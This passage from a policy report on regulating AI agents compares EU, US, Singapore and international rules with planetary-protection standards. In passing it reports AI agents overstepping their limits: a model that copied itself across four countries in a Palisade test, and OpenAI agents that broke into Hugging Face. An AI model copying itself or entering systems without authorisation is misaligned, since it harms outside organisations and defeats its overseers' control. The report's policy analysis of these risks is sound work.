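A developer who publishes a model's weights doesn't know where people will use them, so a regulator would have to grade the release by the most sensitive system that an agent built on the model could plausibly reach. Developers could still freely publish a model that is poor at hacking, but one that is good at it would fall into class 4. The safeguards for that class include live monitoring and a way to stop the agent, and the developer could provide neither after publishing the weights. In practice, this would prohibit publication, at least until defences had improved. A milder rule would require the developer to offer the model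 as a service for some months before publishing the weights, which would produce a record of its behaviour and give others time to fix the flaws it can exploit.

Either rule would hurt outside researchers, who rely on open weights to study models, and the many businesses that run open-weight models to keep private data in-house. A national rule would also bind only that country's developers, while model weights move freely across borders.

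### What law and agreements require in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding list of sensitive targets. It treats AI as high-risk in areas such as critical infrastructure, hiring, credit and law enforcement, and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act classifies systems by the purpose their provider intends. An agent sold to keep a power grid running safely would count as high-risk, but one sold to order office supplies would not, even if it could break into the grid. The Act has no equivalent of COSPAR's rule on accidental impacts with Mars.

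A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists models "making copies of themselves" among those risks. But small models can copy themselves too. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per training token, a 27-billion-parameter model like the one that spread across four countries in Palisade's test would reach the threshold only after about 62 trillion tokens, so it could easily fall below it.

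American federal law does not license agents or sort them into classes. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, using its existing power to protect consumers. The law against computer break-ins is hard to apply because, under the Morris ruling, it requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face.

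California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It counts loss of control as an incident only when someone dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face attack would not have met that part of the definition. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. These deadlines are much shorter than COSPAR's six months, and they need to be because an agent can act within minutes. Both laws cover developers based on the size of their models and businesses, not on where their agents operate.

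Government standards for agents are voluntary so far. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026, which includes work on security and on how agents identify themselves. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to grading agents by their surroundings. It advises organisations to consider which data and outside systems an agent can reach, whether it can write or only read, and whether its actions are reversible, but it does not turn the answers into fixed classes.

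The main international agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

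| Instrument | Legal force | Does it grade agents by where they act? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, but postponed | Yes, by intended use |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | No |
| California and New York laws | Binding, New York's from 2027 | No |
| NIST initiative | Voluntary | Not so far |
| Singapore framework | Voluntary | Partly, as advice without classes |
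| Paris Call | Voluntary | No |

COSPAR's policy is as voluntary as the Paris Call but far more precise. An agency can copy COSPAR's limit of 300,000 spores into its own requirements, but the Paris Call's wording is "where appropriate", so each company decides what it has promised.

### Binding rules or voluntary standards

Voluntary standards are quicker to adopt than laws. COSPAR spent about two years discussing its rules for Icy Worlds, but once the panel had endorsed them in October 2025, final approval took a month. Legislators would struggle to match that, and a law written in 2023 might well have centred on self-replication just before both Anthropic and OpenAI gave it less weight. The Office of Space Commerce similarly argues for learning from real applications before fixing requirements, since nobody has yet carried out some of the activities it hopes to certify. Early rules could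 also favour large companies that can afford compliance staff.

However, planetary protection has had unusually cooperative participants. Most missions have belonged to a few government agencies whose own scientists would suffer if Mars were contaminated. When an AI developer's agent breaks into another company, the developer loses some reputation, but others bear most of the damage. Its competitors may also gain by skipping an expensive safeguard. Developers can already skip outside testing, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Even if most developers follow a standard, it does not protect anyone from those that don't.

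The case for binding rules is therefore stronger for the two stricter classes, where mistakes hurt outsiders and may be irreversible. For the lighter classes, a voluntary standard and a duty to report incidents would probably be enough. ESA's chain suggests how to keep the strict rules current. A law could require operators to meet a recognised standard, and a technical body could revise the list of sensitive zones and the safeguards for each class. The law would have to name the regulator and give it power over tests as well as releases, or it could lead to the same dispute as the FAA's review of Beresheet.

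Reviewers should also be independent of the developer. For its part in returning samples from Mars, ESA set up a re-entry safety panel independent of both the project and the agency, according to Sinibaldi. ESA also requires the spacecraft's safety-critical functions to withstand two failures, which is stricter than the illustrative agent classes, where the test is a single failed barrier.

International agreement would help, since a developer refused permission in one country could move to another, much as Swarm launched its satellites on an Indian rocket. But governments don't have to wait for an agreement. Only the launching side can protect Europa, because no state governs it, whereas hospitals, banks and software registries are all subject to some country's law. That country can require them to refuse agents without the right safeguards, wherever those agents come from.
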